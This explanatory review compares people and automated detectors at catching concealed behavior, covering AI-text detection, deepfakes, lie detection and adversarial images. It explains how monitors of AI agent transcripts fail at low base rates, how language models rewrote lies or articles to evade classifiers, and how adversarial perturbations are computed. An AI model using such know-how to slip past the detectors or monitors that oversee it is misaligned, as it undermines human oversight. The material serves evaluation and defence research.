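# When human observers outperform machine detectors at catching deliberately concealed behavior

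## What does it take to show that people beat a machine detector?

Detecting concealed behavior means distinguishing cases where someone has hidden something, such as a lie, a forged image or misconduct by a computer program, from ordinary cases that look much the same. Both people and classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories, can do this. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that a majority vote of five people who often write with chatbots identified all 30 articles that an AI model had written to evade detection, while the program Fast-DetectGPT caught seven. But in *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a neural network told AI-made faces from real ones with 97% accuracy, while 2,203 students scored 49%, about chance.

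Results like these conflict partly because the concealment differed and partly because the tests differed. Separating these two causes requires a few definitions and careful counting.

### Terms and measures

A detector is any person, program or procedure that judges whether a case is concealed misconduct or ordinary. A monitor is a detector that watches the activity of an AI system. Concealment is the deliberate shaping of a case, by a person or a system, so that a detector will pass it as ordinary. The target is the detector, human or machine, that the concealer means to fool, and the choice of target affects the method. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, studied deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced or altered a person's face. They suggest that a forger trying to fool software might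 match the low-level statistics of genuine footage, while a forger trying to fool viewers might focus on a natural-looking face and plausible motion.

The detection rate is the share of concealed cases that a detector flags; the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone. In a second experiment, with ten-second videos, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues ran a classifier called FaceForensics that flagged 83% of the fakes, where people flagged only 50%. But the classifier also flagged 86% of the genuine videos, against 25% for people, so its flags were useless for finding the fakes. (The paper counts "real" as the positive class, so its "true positive rate" is the share of genuine items that a detector accepts.)

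Two measures combine the rates. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random concealed case as more suspicious than a random ordinary one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sensitivity index d′ comes from signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. The theory supposes that a detector assigns each case a suspicion score and flags everything above some threshold. If the scores of ordinary and of concealed cases form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations:

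d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. WISE's online tutorial *Signal Detection* gives the example of an observer with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.30, whose d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.81. Under the same assumptions, AUC is the share of the area to the left of d′/√2. The d′ and AUC values below come from these formulas.

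| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| FaceForensics on videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 83% | 86% | −0.13 | 0.46 |
| People on the same videos | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Observer in the WISE example | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| The same observer with a stricter threshold | 50% | 3.5% | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| Monitor in the transcript example below | 90% | 1% | 3.61 | 0.99 |

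When the threshold rises, the WISE observer becomes much more cautious and misses far more, but is no worse at telling the cases apart. A comparison that reports only detection rates can therefore make a readiness to flag look like skill.

### When misconduct is rare

Neither d′ nor AUC depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that involve concealment. Suppose a company holds 1,000,000 transcripts, each recording what an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) read, wrote and did during a task, and 100 of them contain misconduct. A monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so under 1% of its flags are right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

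On a test set with equal numbers of bad and ordinary transcripts, 99% of the same monitor's flags would be right. All three studies named so far used test sets split evenly in this way. Postiglione and colleagues also list as a limitation that their experiment directed people's attention to authenticity, whereas someone browsing social media is not looking for fakes and rarely sees one.

AUC is a poor guide here because it averages over every threshold, including those that produce more alarms than anyone could review. Researchers who test automatic detectors often report the detection rate at a fixed low false alarm rate, such as 1%, instead. This is hard to do with people, who give few verdicts and often answer only yes or no. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the majority vote produced no false alarms on 150 human-written articles. That is an excellent record, but a panel with a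 true false alarm rate of 2% would match it about one time in twenty, and would wrongly flag about 20,000 of the million transcripts.

### Concealment and mere difficulty

A case can be hard even when nobody has hidden anything in it. The picture may be blurred or noisy, or the data may differ from what the detector was trained on, which is called a distribution shift. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell drawings that contain a closed outline from drawings that do not. On drawings like those it had trained on, the network scored 99.95%, while people, who had to pick the closed outline from a pair, scored 88%. When the researchers changed the color of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, but people who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 91%. People did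 better on the altered drawings, but no one had designed those drawings to deceive.

The same caution applies to the study by Postiglione and colleagues. They asked 100 volunteers to film themselves at home on their phones, made deepfakes of the recordings with a publicly available face-swapping tool, and showed both kinds of video to 100 other people and 95 automatic detectors. The average person judged 78% correctly and the average detector 54%. The home footage was darker and blurrier than the standard benchmark also used in the study, and the face was visible in 81% of frames instead of practically all. The detectors had trained on clearer material, and nobody had adjusted the fakes to evade them. The pooled detectors were confidently wrong about seven videos on which the pooled people were not. The detectors classified all seven as fake, but they were genuine recordings and so concealed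 nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people cope better than detectors with poor footage, but weak evidence about how either would do against a forger trying to fool them.

To measure resistance to concealment, an experimenter has to add concealment while keeping the difficulty otherwise fixed. Russell and colleagues came close to this with articles written by OpenAI's o1-Pro model. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of those written under a plain prompt and 23% of those written under a prompt meant to evade detection, while the human readers' majority vote caught 97% and 100%, respectively. The two sets contained different articles, so they were only loosely matched, but differences in topic are unlikely to explain why the detector's rate fell so far while the readers' rate did not fall.

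### Conditions of a fair comparison

People and the detector should judge the same cases with the same information, which is hard to arrange. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* distinguishes what a system can do (competence) from what it does under the constraints of a particular test (performance). Human vision is sharp only at its center, while a program may receive every part of a digital image at full resolution, so the two may get different information from the same photograph. Funke and colleagues found that a previously reported difference between people and machines in recognizing objects disappeared once they made the test conditions more alike. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* also points out that people, unlike algorithms, tire over repeated trials.

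The concealed and ordinary cases should differ only in the concealment. Otherwise a detector can beat people by picking up on an accidental difference between the two sets. In the outline experiment, a second network that could see only small patches of each drawing still reached almost 90%, apparently because short line ends showed which outlines were open. Russell and colleagues guarded against such shortcuts by pairing each human article with an AI article of the same title and similar length.

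Time limits can determine whether people outperform machines. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 AI models. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question scored 67%, and 13 models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 81%, and only 6 models beat them. The researchers also audited 101 benchmark papers, of which only 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated a time limit. The *HumanVQA* questions involved no concealment, but spotting a forgery probably depends on time at least as much as answering a question about a picture does.

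*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks that any human baseline state at least how long people had and what resources they could use, because a careless test can understate people's abilities as well as a model's. It also mentions money. The readers of AI text earned $2 an article and had to write a paragraph defending each verdict. The students who judged faces received course credit and rated 200 faces in a session of about 100 minutes. It is unknown how much of the gap between the two results comes from such differences.

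A fair comparison also includes the best detector as well as the average one. The opening example about AI-written articles overstates the human lead, because the strongest version of the commercial detector Pangram caught 29 of the 30 articles that Fast-DetectGPT mostly missed. It did wrongly flag three of the 30 human-written articles, while the human majority vote flagged none. Averages can hide strong detectors. On the standard benchmark in the deepfake study, the average person scored 74% and the average detector 61%, but the detectors' scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of the 95 detectors probably beat the average person. On the phone videos, the standard deviation was only 4 points and the gap was 25, so it is very unlikely that any detector did. People vary just as much. Four readers with little experience of writing with AI caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly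 flagged about half of the human ones. Whoever selects the best people or programs should then test them on new cases, because the top score on any one test is partly luck.

Results for single judges and majority votes need to be reported separately. If five judges are each right 74% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89% of the time. Pooling helped people about that much on the standard deepfake benchmark, raising their accuracy from 74% to 89%, and it raised the detectors' accuracy from 61% to 87%. Comparing one person with the pooled detectors would show a clear machine win, but people led by 13 points as individuals and by 2 as groups, and the margins of error for the two groups overlap. A majority vote can also hide an individual failure, since one of the five expert readers caught none of the 30 articles, while the panel caught them all.

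### Human labels as the truth

In the detection experiments above, the researchers knew which items were fake because they had made the fakes themselves or taken them from data sets whose creators had made them. For many other data sets, the makers don't know the true answers and use people's judgments as labels, usually decided by majority vote. Scoring a machine against those labels cannot show that the machine is better than the people. Suppose that people mislabel 50 of 1,000 cases. A machine that judges every case correctly disagrees with them 50 times and scores 95%, while the people score 100% by their own labels. Successful concealment makes this worse, because concealed cases that nobody noticed are labeled as ordinary, and each one the machine finds counts as a false alarm.

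Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a partial way out that uses only the agreement rates among several annotators. Two annotators agree at least whenever both are right. If one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives a ceiling:

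average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

A machine's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the majority label. This holds if, in the cases where the majority label is wrong, the machine gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If annotators in a large pool agree with one another 81% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 90%. A machine that agrees with their majority label 93% of the time must then be more accurate than the average annotator. With 10,000 cases, the method gives about 99% confidence in that conclusion, but with 1,000 it gives practically none. Xu and colleagues applied the method to language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and concluded that several models were very probably superhuman.

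When the only verdicts are "concealed" and "ordinary", the assumption about the machine holds only if the machine is right on more than half of the cases that the majority label gets wrong. A machine trained on human labels could easily fall short of that when the concealment was designed to fool people. Experimenters do better if they plant the concealed cases themselves and record which ones they are.

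## Are people or classifiers better at detecting lies?

In most lie-detection experiments, researchers know who is lying because they ask some volunteers to lie and others to be honest, or secretly record who cheats in a game. They then show the volunteers' statements to judges. People who have only the statement do little better than guessing, and a classifier trained on similar statements usually does better. People do far better when they can question the speaker or check the speaker's claims. A liar who knows how a particular person or classifier judges statements can fool either one.

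### Judging a statement unaided

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who worked in real time without training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognized 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so their false alarm rate was 39%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.20 and an AUC of about 0.56 under the formulas given earlier.

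Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains why people correctly identify 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. It holds that most of what people tell one another is honest, so listeners believe by default and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as a plain motive to lie or behavior they associate with lying. Accuracy therefore depends on p, the share of statements that are lies. The average judge in Bond and DePaulo's data is right about 0.47p + 0.61(1 − p) of the time, which is 54% when half the statements are lies and 60% when a tenth are. Someone who believed everything would score 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, while catching no lies. Nearly all experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data to examine the effects of this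 practice.

Researchers have offered two explanations for the low detection rate. People may look for the wrong signs, or lies may leave few signs to find. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, though such behavior is a poor guide to lying. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in four meta-analyses, the first of which related 66 cues to people's judgments across 153 samples. They concluded that people mostly rely on valid cues, whatever they may say about gaze, and fail mainly because those cues are weak. Teaching people better cues would help a great deal if they were using the wrong ones, but if the cues are weak, they need better evidence.

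### Context, questions and withheld evidence

Background knowledge can help people detect lies because it gives them something to compare a statement with. Blair, Levine and Shaw tested this in ten studies published in 2010. All but one varied only the contextual information, so differences in the speakers' demeanor could not explain those results. Judges with meaningful context did significantly better than chance, according to a passage quoted in Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010). Reid sells interrogation training, so it has an interest in the finding.

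Skilled questioning produces the highest scores in this literature. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert interviewed 33 students after a quiz. Jarrett (2014) describes the design in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*. The quiz questions were hard, correct answers earned cash, and each student's partner secretly worked for the researchers. Four students looked at the answer sheet when the researcher left the room. The expert then spent about four minutes asking each student how they had known the right answers, how someone might cheat, and what the partner would say when interviewed next. The expert identified all four cheaters and cleared everyone else.

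In a second experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews, 40 of them after games in which someone had cheated. Their judgments about whether cheating had occurred were correct in 97.8% of the interviews. Students who only watched recordings were correct 79.1% of the time in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second.

These scores are weaker evidence of skill at detecting lies than they appear. With only four cheaters among 33 students, an interviewer who cleared everybody would have been right 88% of the time. All four cheaters also confessed, as did the culprits in 34 of the 40 cheating cases in the second experiment. No innocent student confessed, so confession was a reliable signal, but hearing a confession is easier than recognizing a lie the speaker maintains. The 97.8% accuracy over 89 interviews amounts to two errors. If both were among the six cheating cases without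 a confession, the agents caught only four of those six.

Levine's review *Active Deception Detection* concludes that merely interacting with speakers or asking them questions works about as well as passively watching them. The methods that work gather facts to check the story against, prompt answers that differ between liars and honest people, or encourage the speaker to confess. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), which summarizes Levine's findings, reports accuracy of up to 77% for expert questioning, well below that in the quiz experiments.

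An interviewer can also hold back what the police already know, a technique called the strategic use of evidence (Sandham, 2020, *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*). The interviewer first asks for a full account without interrupting, then asks specific questions that bear on the evidence without revealing it. Suppose a camera recorded the suspect in a shop. An innocent person will probably mention the visit, while a guilty one who does not know about the camera may deny it.

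*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and colleagues, 2006) tested whether interviewers can learn to use evidence strategically. A related paper, *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2007), describes 82 police trainees, only some of whom had been taught the technique, questioning 82 mock suspects. Trained interviewers judged more than 85% of cases correctly, according to *How to expose a liar*, innovations-report's account of Hartwig's doctoral thesis. Untrained interviewers did no better than the mediocre record of experienced officers in an earlier study. Guilty suspects clearly contradicted the evidence when facing trained interviewers. In a later thesis by Ahlgren, 40 people questioned computer-generated suspects in a fictional terrorism case. Those with training were better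 at recognizing truthful suspects, which lowers the false alarm rate but does not by itself catch more liars.

The technique works only when the interviewer has evidence to withhold and the suspect does not know about it. The interviewer then has much more to go on than the wording of a statement, which is all the classifiers below receive. The interviewers' 85% therefore cannot be compared directly with a classifier's score.

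### Training a classifier on lies

To train a text classifier to detect lies, researchers collect statements, label each as truthful or deceptive, and turn each one into a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the numbers are counts of words and short phrases. Other versions count words in categories from a psychological dictionary, such as feelings or time, or use a language model to represent the meaning of the whole text. A training procedure finds the weighting of the numbers that best separates the two labels, and the researchers then test the classifier on statements they left out of training. The classifier has no information about the event described, so it can only use differences in wording between the lies and truths in its training set.

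Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of this work. Across 3,653 models and 97 datasets, pooled accuracy was 74.4% for an even split of lies and truths, with a 95% interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. That is 20 percentage points above Bond and DePaulo's figure for people, though the statements were different. Trained coders who score statements on a fixed list of cues reach about 70%, which narrows the gap. Much of the classifiers' advantage seems to come from systematically combining many weak cues, which people can also do, though slowly. Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75% that current research practice is unlikely to raise.

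Classifiers also performed poorly on imbalanced data. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, their average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always choosing the larger class.

Flaws in the data may have inflated the 74.4% figure. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. In 26%, the researchers inferred the labels, sometimes from the opinions of human raters, who are poor at detecting lies. A quarter of the reports used a family of hotel-review datasets in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. A classifier could score well on these by telling the two groups of writers apart, even if it had learned nothing about lying.

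Testing on a different dataset exposes such shortcuts, but researchers had done this for only 24% of the models. Accuracy in those tests was 4.7 percentage points lower on average, though individual drops can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained to recognize dishonest opinions fell to chance on false statements about people's plans.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, looked for cues to deception that hold across datasets and found hardly any. A commonly used dictionary-based score for how authentic a text sounds correlated with honesty in two collections of opinions but with deception in personal stories about future plans. They also built new collections of texts in German and English that separate lying from being wrong. Participants wrote arguments for claims such as "eating watermelon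 seeds causes indigestion" and reported what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe it, even if it was factually correct. In the later versions, participants reported their beliefs before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change the writer's mind.

None of the usual cues had a statistically significant relationship with deception in these collections. Classifiers trained on one of the older opinion datasets reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8. F1 combines a detector's misses and false alarms, and random guessing scores about 0.5. The same kinds of classifier stayed close to 0.5 on the new collections, even though they had trained on texts from the same source, so a mismatch between datasets cannot explain the low scores. The wording of these arguments seems to contain almost no usable signs of dishonesty. However, the writers had little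 at stake, and arguing for an odd claim at a researcher's request may not feel much like lying. A witness's lie about a crime could well leave more signs.

Common test sets would make such comparisons easier. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) presents a collection meant to provide them.

### Language models as lie detectors

A general-purpose language model that has not been trained on labeled lies performs much like an unaided person at detecting them. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 statements from five published datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with quiz players suspected of cheating. Of the models' 39,200 judgments, 54.6% were correct. The models called 58.3% of the statements truthful. Since the statements were split roughly evenly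 between truths and lies, this implies that the models recognized about 46% of lies and 63% of truths, close to the human rates of 47% and 61%.

The experiment mainly tested whether theories of deception would help the models detect lies. Each model applied the principles of one of seven theories, and in half of the runs a search program also supplied relevant passages from that theory's main publications. The passages made no difference to accuracy (54.5% with them). The choice of theory had little effect on the models' ability to tell lies from truths (d′), with accuracy ranging from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it had a large effect on their threshold for calling a statement a lie. Models judged 88% of statements truthful under truth-default theory, compared with 32% under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details others can check.

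Two of the four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three, so the 54.6% may not hold for later models. Loconte and colleagues estimate a smaller gap, with large language models only 1.2 points below simple statistical classifiers, but their estimate rests on 12 reports, and some of the models in them did not rely on prompting alone. Among models that researchers had trained further on labeled lies, the smaller language models known as transformers did best, scoring 3.5 points above the simple classifiers. Labeled examples of the relevant kind of lie therefore seem to help a classifier more than general language ability does.

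### Rewriting lies to fool one judge or the other

In most of these studies, the liars were trying to convince other people, if anyone. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, made the intended target of the lies part of the experiment. They took stories from Hippocorpus, a collection in which volunteers described a memorable event from the past six months and summarized it in two or three sentences. Other volunteers saw only a summary and invented a story to fit it. The researchers trained two classifiers on stories from this collection and kept 505 (243 true and 262 invented) for testing. One classifier counted words and short phrases. The other was FLAN-T5, a language model further trained (fine-tuned) on the labeled stories.

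In the first study, 981 people judged ten stories each. Some rated how truthful each story was. Others rated only how detailed it was, which the researchers used as a measure of truthfulness because accounts of real events tend to contain more detail. Each story's score was the average of about three ratings. On the unaltered stories, truthfulness ratings had an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing, and detail ratings had an AUC of 0.58. The word-count classifier reached 0.67 and the fine-tuned model reached 0.79.

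The benefit of rating detail replicated only weakly. In earlier experiments, people given this instruction reached accuracies of 65–70%, and in one of those experiments the average ratings of true and false statements were 0.97 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.30 here. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the older experiments were easier, partly because their speakers described recent campus activities and their interviewers probed for detail.

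The researchers then had GPT-4-turbo rewrite the invented stories, but not the true ones, to seem truthful to humans. People could no longer reliably tell the two apart under either instruction. The word-count classifier's AUC did not fall, and the fine-tuned model's stayed at 0.75 or above. But the rewriting was meant to fool only people, which put them at a disadvantage.

The second study corrected for that by using a newer model, GPT-4o, to produce two new versions of every invented story. For one version, GPT-4o was told that human readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the other, it was given the ten word stems and phrases most important to the word-count classifier, including "ago", "year" and "recent", and the probability of truth that the classifier had given the original story. GPT-4o had one attempt at each story and no feedback. Another 302 people rated the new versions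 for detail, and the word-count classifier scored the same versions. The table gives the AUC for each combination, with 99% intervals in brackets. The first row comes from the first study.

| Invented stories | People rating detail | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.58 (0.51–0.65) | 0.67 (0.61–0.74) |
| Rewritten to fool people | 0.50 (0.43–0.56) | 0.65 (0.59–0.71) |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |

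People and the classifier each failed on the stories designed to fool them and did about as well as before on the others. Kleinberg and colleagues call this pattern target alignment. The classifier flagged 55% of the invented stories aimed at it and 54% of the true ones. People outperformed it on these stories because its performance collapsed. Their own score was 0.61, hardly different from their 0.58 on unaltered stories.

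The human lead on those stories is probably real. The two intervals just touch, but if the errors of people and classifier were independent, a gap of 0.13 would be more than three standard errors. Still, people were weak detectors compared with a classifier that had stopped working, and even their 0.61 came from averaging about three people's ratings per story. The second study included nobody who simply judged truthfulness, and in the first study such people performed at chance even on unaltered stories. The researchers also did not rewrite any stories to fool the fine-tuned model, which had been the best detector. They gave neither the people nor the classifier any indication that the stories might have been altered.

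Length complicates the result further. GPT-4o was told to keep the stories about as long as before, but its versions averaged 242 words when aimed at people and 215 when aimed at the classifier, while the true stories averaged nearly 360. If lengths roughly follow bell curves, a program that only counted words would have had an AUC of about 0.72 on the first set and 0.75 on the second, better than either judge in the experiment. A second program as crude as the classifier could therefore have caught the lies that the classifier missed, with no human judgment involved. People rating detail may have been responding partly to length, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the stories aimed at people were short too and still fooled them.

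The same group later attacked a stronger classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model ModernBERT on Hippocorpus until it reached an AUC of 0.86. Human volunteers and another language model, Llama 3.3, then tried to reverse its verdicts by rewriting stories it had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. Some had to make an invented story look true, and others had to make a true story look invented. They had up to ten attempts at each story and saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt.

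Llama 3.3 got 90.6% of the invented stories past the classifier, while human attackers got 52.7% past it. People made 52.2% of true stories look false, compared with 4.2% for Llama 3.3. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.59 after the human attacks but only to 0.77 after Llama's, which makes the classifier look more robust against Llama than it was. Llama's rewriting made nearly every story look more truthful, so the invented stories still tended to rank as more suspicious than the true ones, even though most scored below the threshold. The 90.6% matters more for a classifier in use, because honest people rarely try to sound like liars. Readers in this experiment rated only whether the rewritten stories fitted the original summaries, so the experiment provides no human lie-detection score to compare with the classifier's.

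The human attackers' methods bear on the old dispute over whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because the cues are weak. To make a lie sound true, the attackers cut words about thinking and used relatively more words about seeing and hearing. They did the reverse to make a truth sound false. Theories of deception predict these differences. The attackers had feedback from the classifier, but Pfründer and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the pattern. If they are right, people have a fairly good idea of how lies differ from truths, and score near chance as judges because the differences are small. By contrast, Llama 3.3 made much the same changes whether it was supposed to make a story sound true or false.

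A false statement may get past a classifier without anyone intending to conceal it. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 only to paraphrase the stories, with no mention of deception, 35.4% of the invented ones passed as true after a single rewrite, compared with 53.8% when it was told to make them look true. Some of the 35.4% may have passed because the chosen stories were ones on which the classifier had started out unusually confident. Even so, someone who asks a language model to tidy up a false statement could get it past such a classifier without knowing the classifier exists.

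## Do inputs designed to fool a neural network also fool people?

In the story-rewriting experiments, people and the classifier each failed on the lies meant to fool them. Images allow a sharper test of that pattern because a program can calculate which changes to a picture will mislead a neural network. An input deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it is called an adversarial example. Changes calculated to mislead an ordinary network hardly affect people who have time to look, but those calculated to mislead a network trained to resist attack often fool people too. Some of these, however, turn the picture into a picture of something else.

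In most of the experiments, participants judge what an image shows, not whether someone has tampered with it. They can answer correctly without noticing the tampering, so the results measure whether it misleads people more than whether they can detect it.

### How to make an adversarial image

A computer represents a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. A network that classifies images turns this list into a probability for each possible label.

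An attacker needs a loss function, a formula for how wrong the network is. The usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss is almost 0 when p is 99% and about 7 when p is 0.1%. The attacker then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is how fast the loss rises as each number in the image increases. Training a network uses much the same calculation, except that training adjusts the network and leaves the image alone. Finally, the attacker sets a limit, ε, on how far any number may move, so that the picture still looks much as it did. The simplest attack takes a single step:

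x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the gradient. The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 if increasing the corresponding number in x would raise the loss, or −1 if it would lower it. Every number therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) credits the one-step method to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. To make the network output a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers it.

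A simple classifier shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the image's 150,528 numbers, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results into a score s, and gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A certain photograph scores 5, which gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%. The attacker moves every number by 2/255, or about 0.0078, in whichever direction lowers the score. This is two of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen. Each move lowers the score by only 0.000078, but together they lower it by 11.8, to −6.8, and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.1%. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the score by only about 0.03, too little to affect the result, because the moves would mostly cancel out.

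In a real network, the gradient shifts as the image changes. So stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and bring any pixel value that has passed the limit back to it.

Calculating the gradient requires access to the network. An attacker without access can build the change against other networks, and it often carries over to the target. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain, so every attack on people depends on this kind of transfer.

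### Brief glances and slight biases

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, chose conditions that gave images designed to fool neural networks a good chance of fooling people too. They attacked ten networks at once and blurred the networks' input the way the eye blurs anything away from the center of gaze. In the main test, they changed each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels, enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupt visual processing, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

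For comparison, the researchers turned the same change upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the image. The flipped changes altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that weren't used to build the attack, while the unflipped ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

People also made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points. Its group sizes exactly match those of the 2018 experiment, and it seems to report the same data. The alterations also pushed people toward a particular answer. In another test, Elsayed and colleagues showed people a picture of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an airplane, altered by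 up to 40 levels so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People who had to answer "cat" or "dog" chose "dog" more often than chance. This bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

People with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. People who can take their time may resist such attacks in general, perhaps because the brain, unlike the attacked networks, sends signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones. Or people may have weaknesses that attacks built on these networks miss.

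Veerabadran and colleagues looked for smaller effects without time pressure. They showed people two copies of the same photograph, each altered toward a different label, and left both on the screen until the person chose. For example, people might see two copies of a photograph of an omelet, one altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness levels, 52% of people's choices matched the attack's prediction, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to build the attack. Averaged over limits from 2 to 16 levels, the human figure was about 56%.

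With 389 participants, even the 52% is unlikely to be due to chance, so people and networks share some sensitivity to these changes. But the changes have only a small effect on what people recognize. Participants asked to name the object in a single image made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels.

### Guessing the network's answer

People might be able to work out what a network has mistaken an image for if they share more of its perception than they realize. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. Many of the images were meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as a set of slanted lines labeled a baseball. Others were handwritten digits, photographs or models of solid objects, altered to change the network's answer. In most of the experiments, participants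 were told that a machine had given surprising answers and tried to guess them.

When participants chose between the network's label for an image and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose among 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how networks classify images, even images made to fool the networks.

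That 88% is the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, not the share of images on which they agreed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) reanalyzed the data and found that the average participant matched the network on about 10% of the 48 images, where guessing would give 2%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half the images. By the original method of counting, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network.

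Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments. In one, they replaced the random wrong labels with labels that suited the picture's obvious features. For example, participants had to choose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve that a network had labeled a volcano. Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% for random labels and 25% for guessing. In another experiment, the researchers generated patterns like television static that two networks confidently labeled as objects. People's agreement with the networks was at chance overall and did not beat chance on any single image.

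Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They ran a version in which people chose between the network's top two labels, and 91% of the participants beat chance. But the average agreement was only 62%, and when a network has more than 99% confidence in its first label, people may find the second easy to reject. The reanalysis is more convincing as a measure of how much people and networks agree. Dujmović and colleagues see the low agreement as support for the theory that networks rely on image features that people ignore.

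Failing to predict a network's mistake doesn't make people worse at catching it. A reviewer who sees static labeled "armadillo" can reject the label without knowing why the network chose it. Zhou and Firestone also point out that people can say an image looks like a bagel without believing that it is one, whereas the networks had to pick the best label from a fixed list. Some of the human advantage on meaningless patterns may therefore come from being free to answer "none of these".

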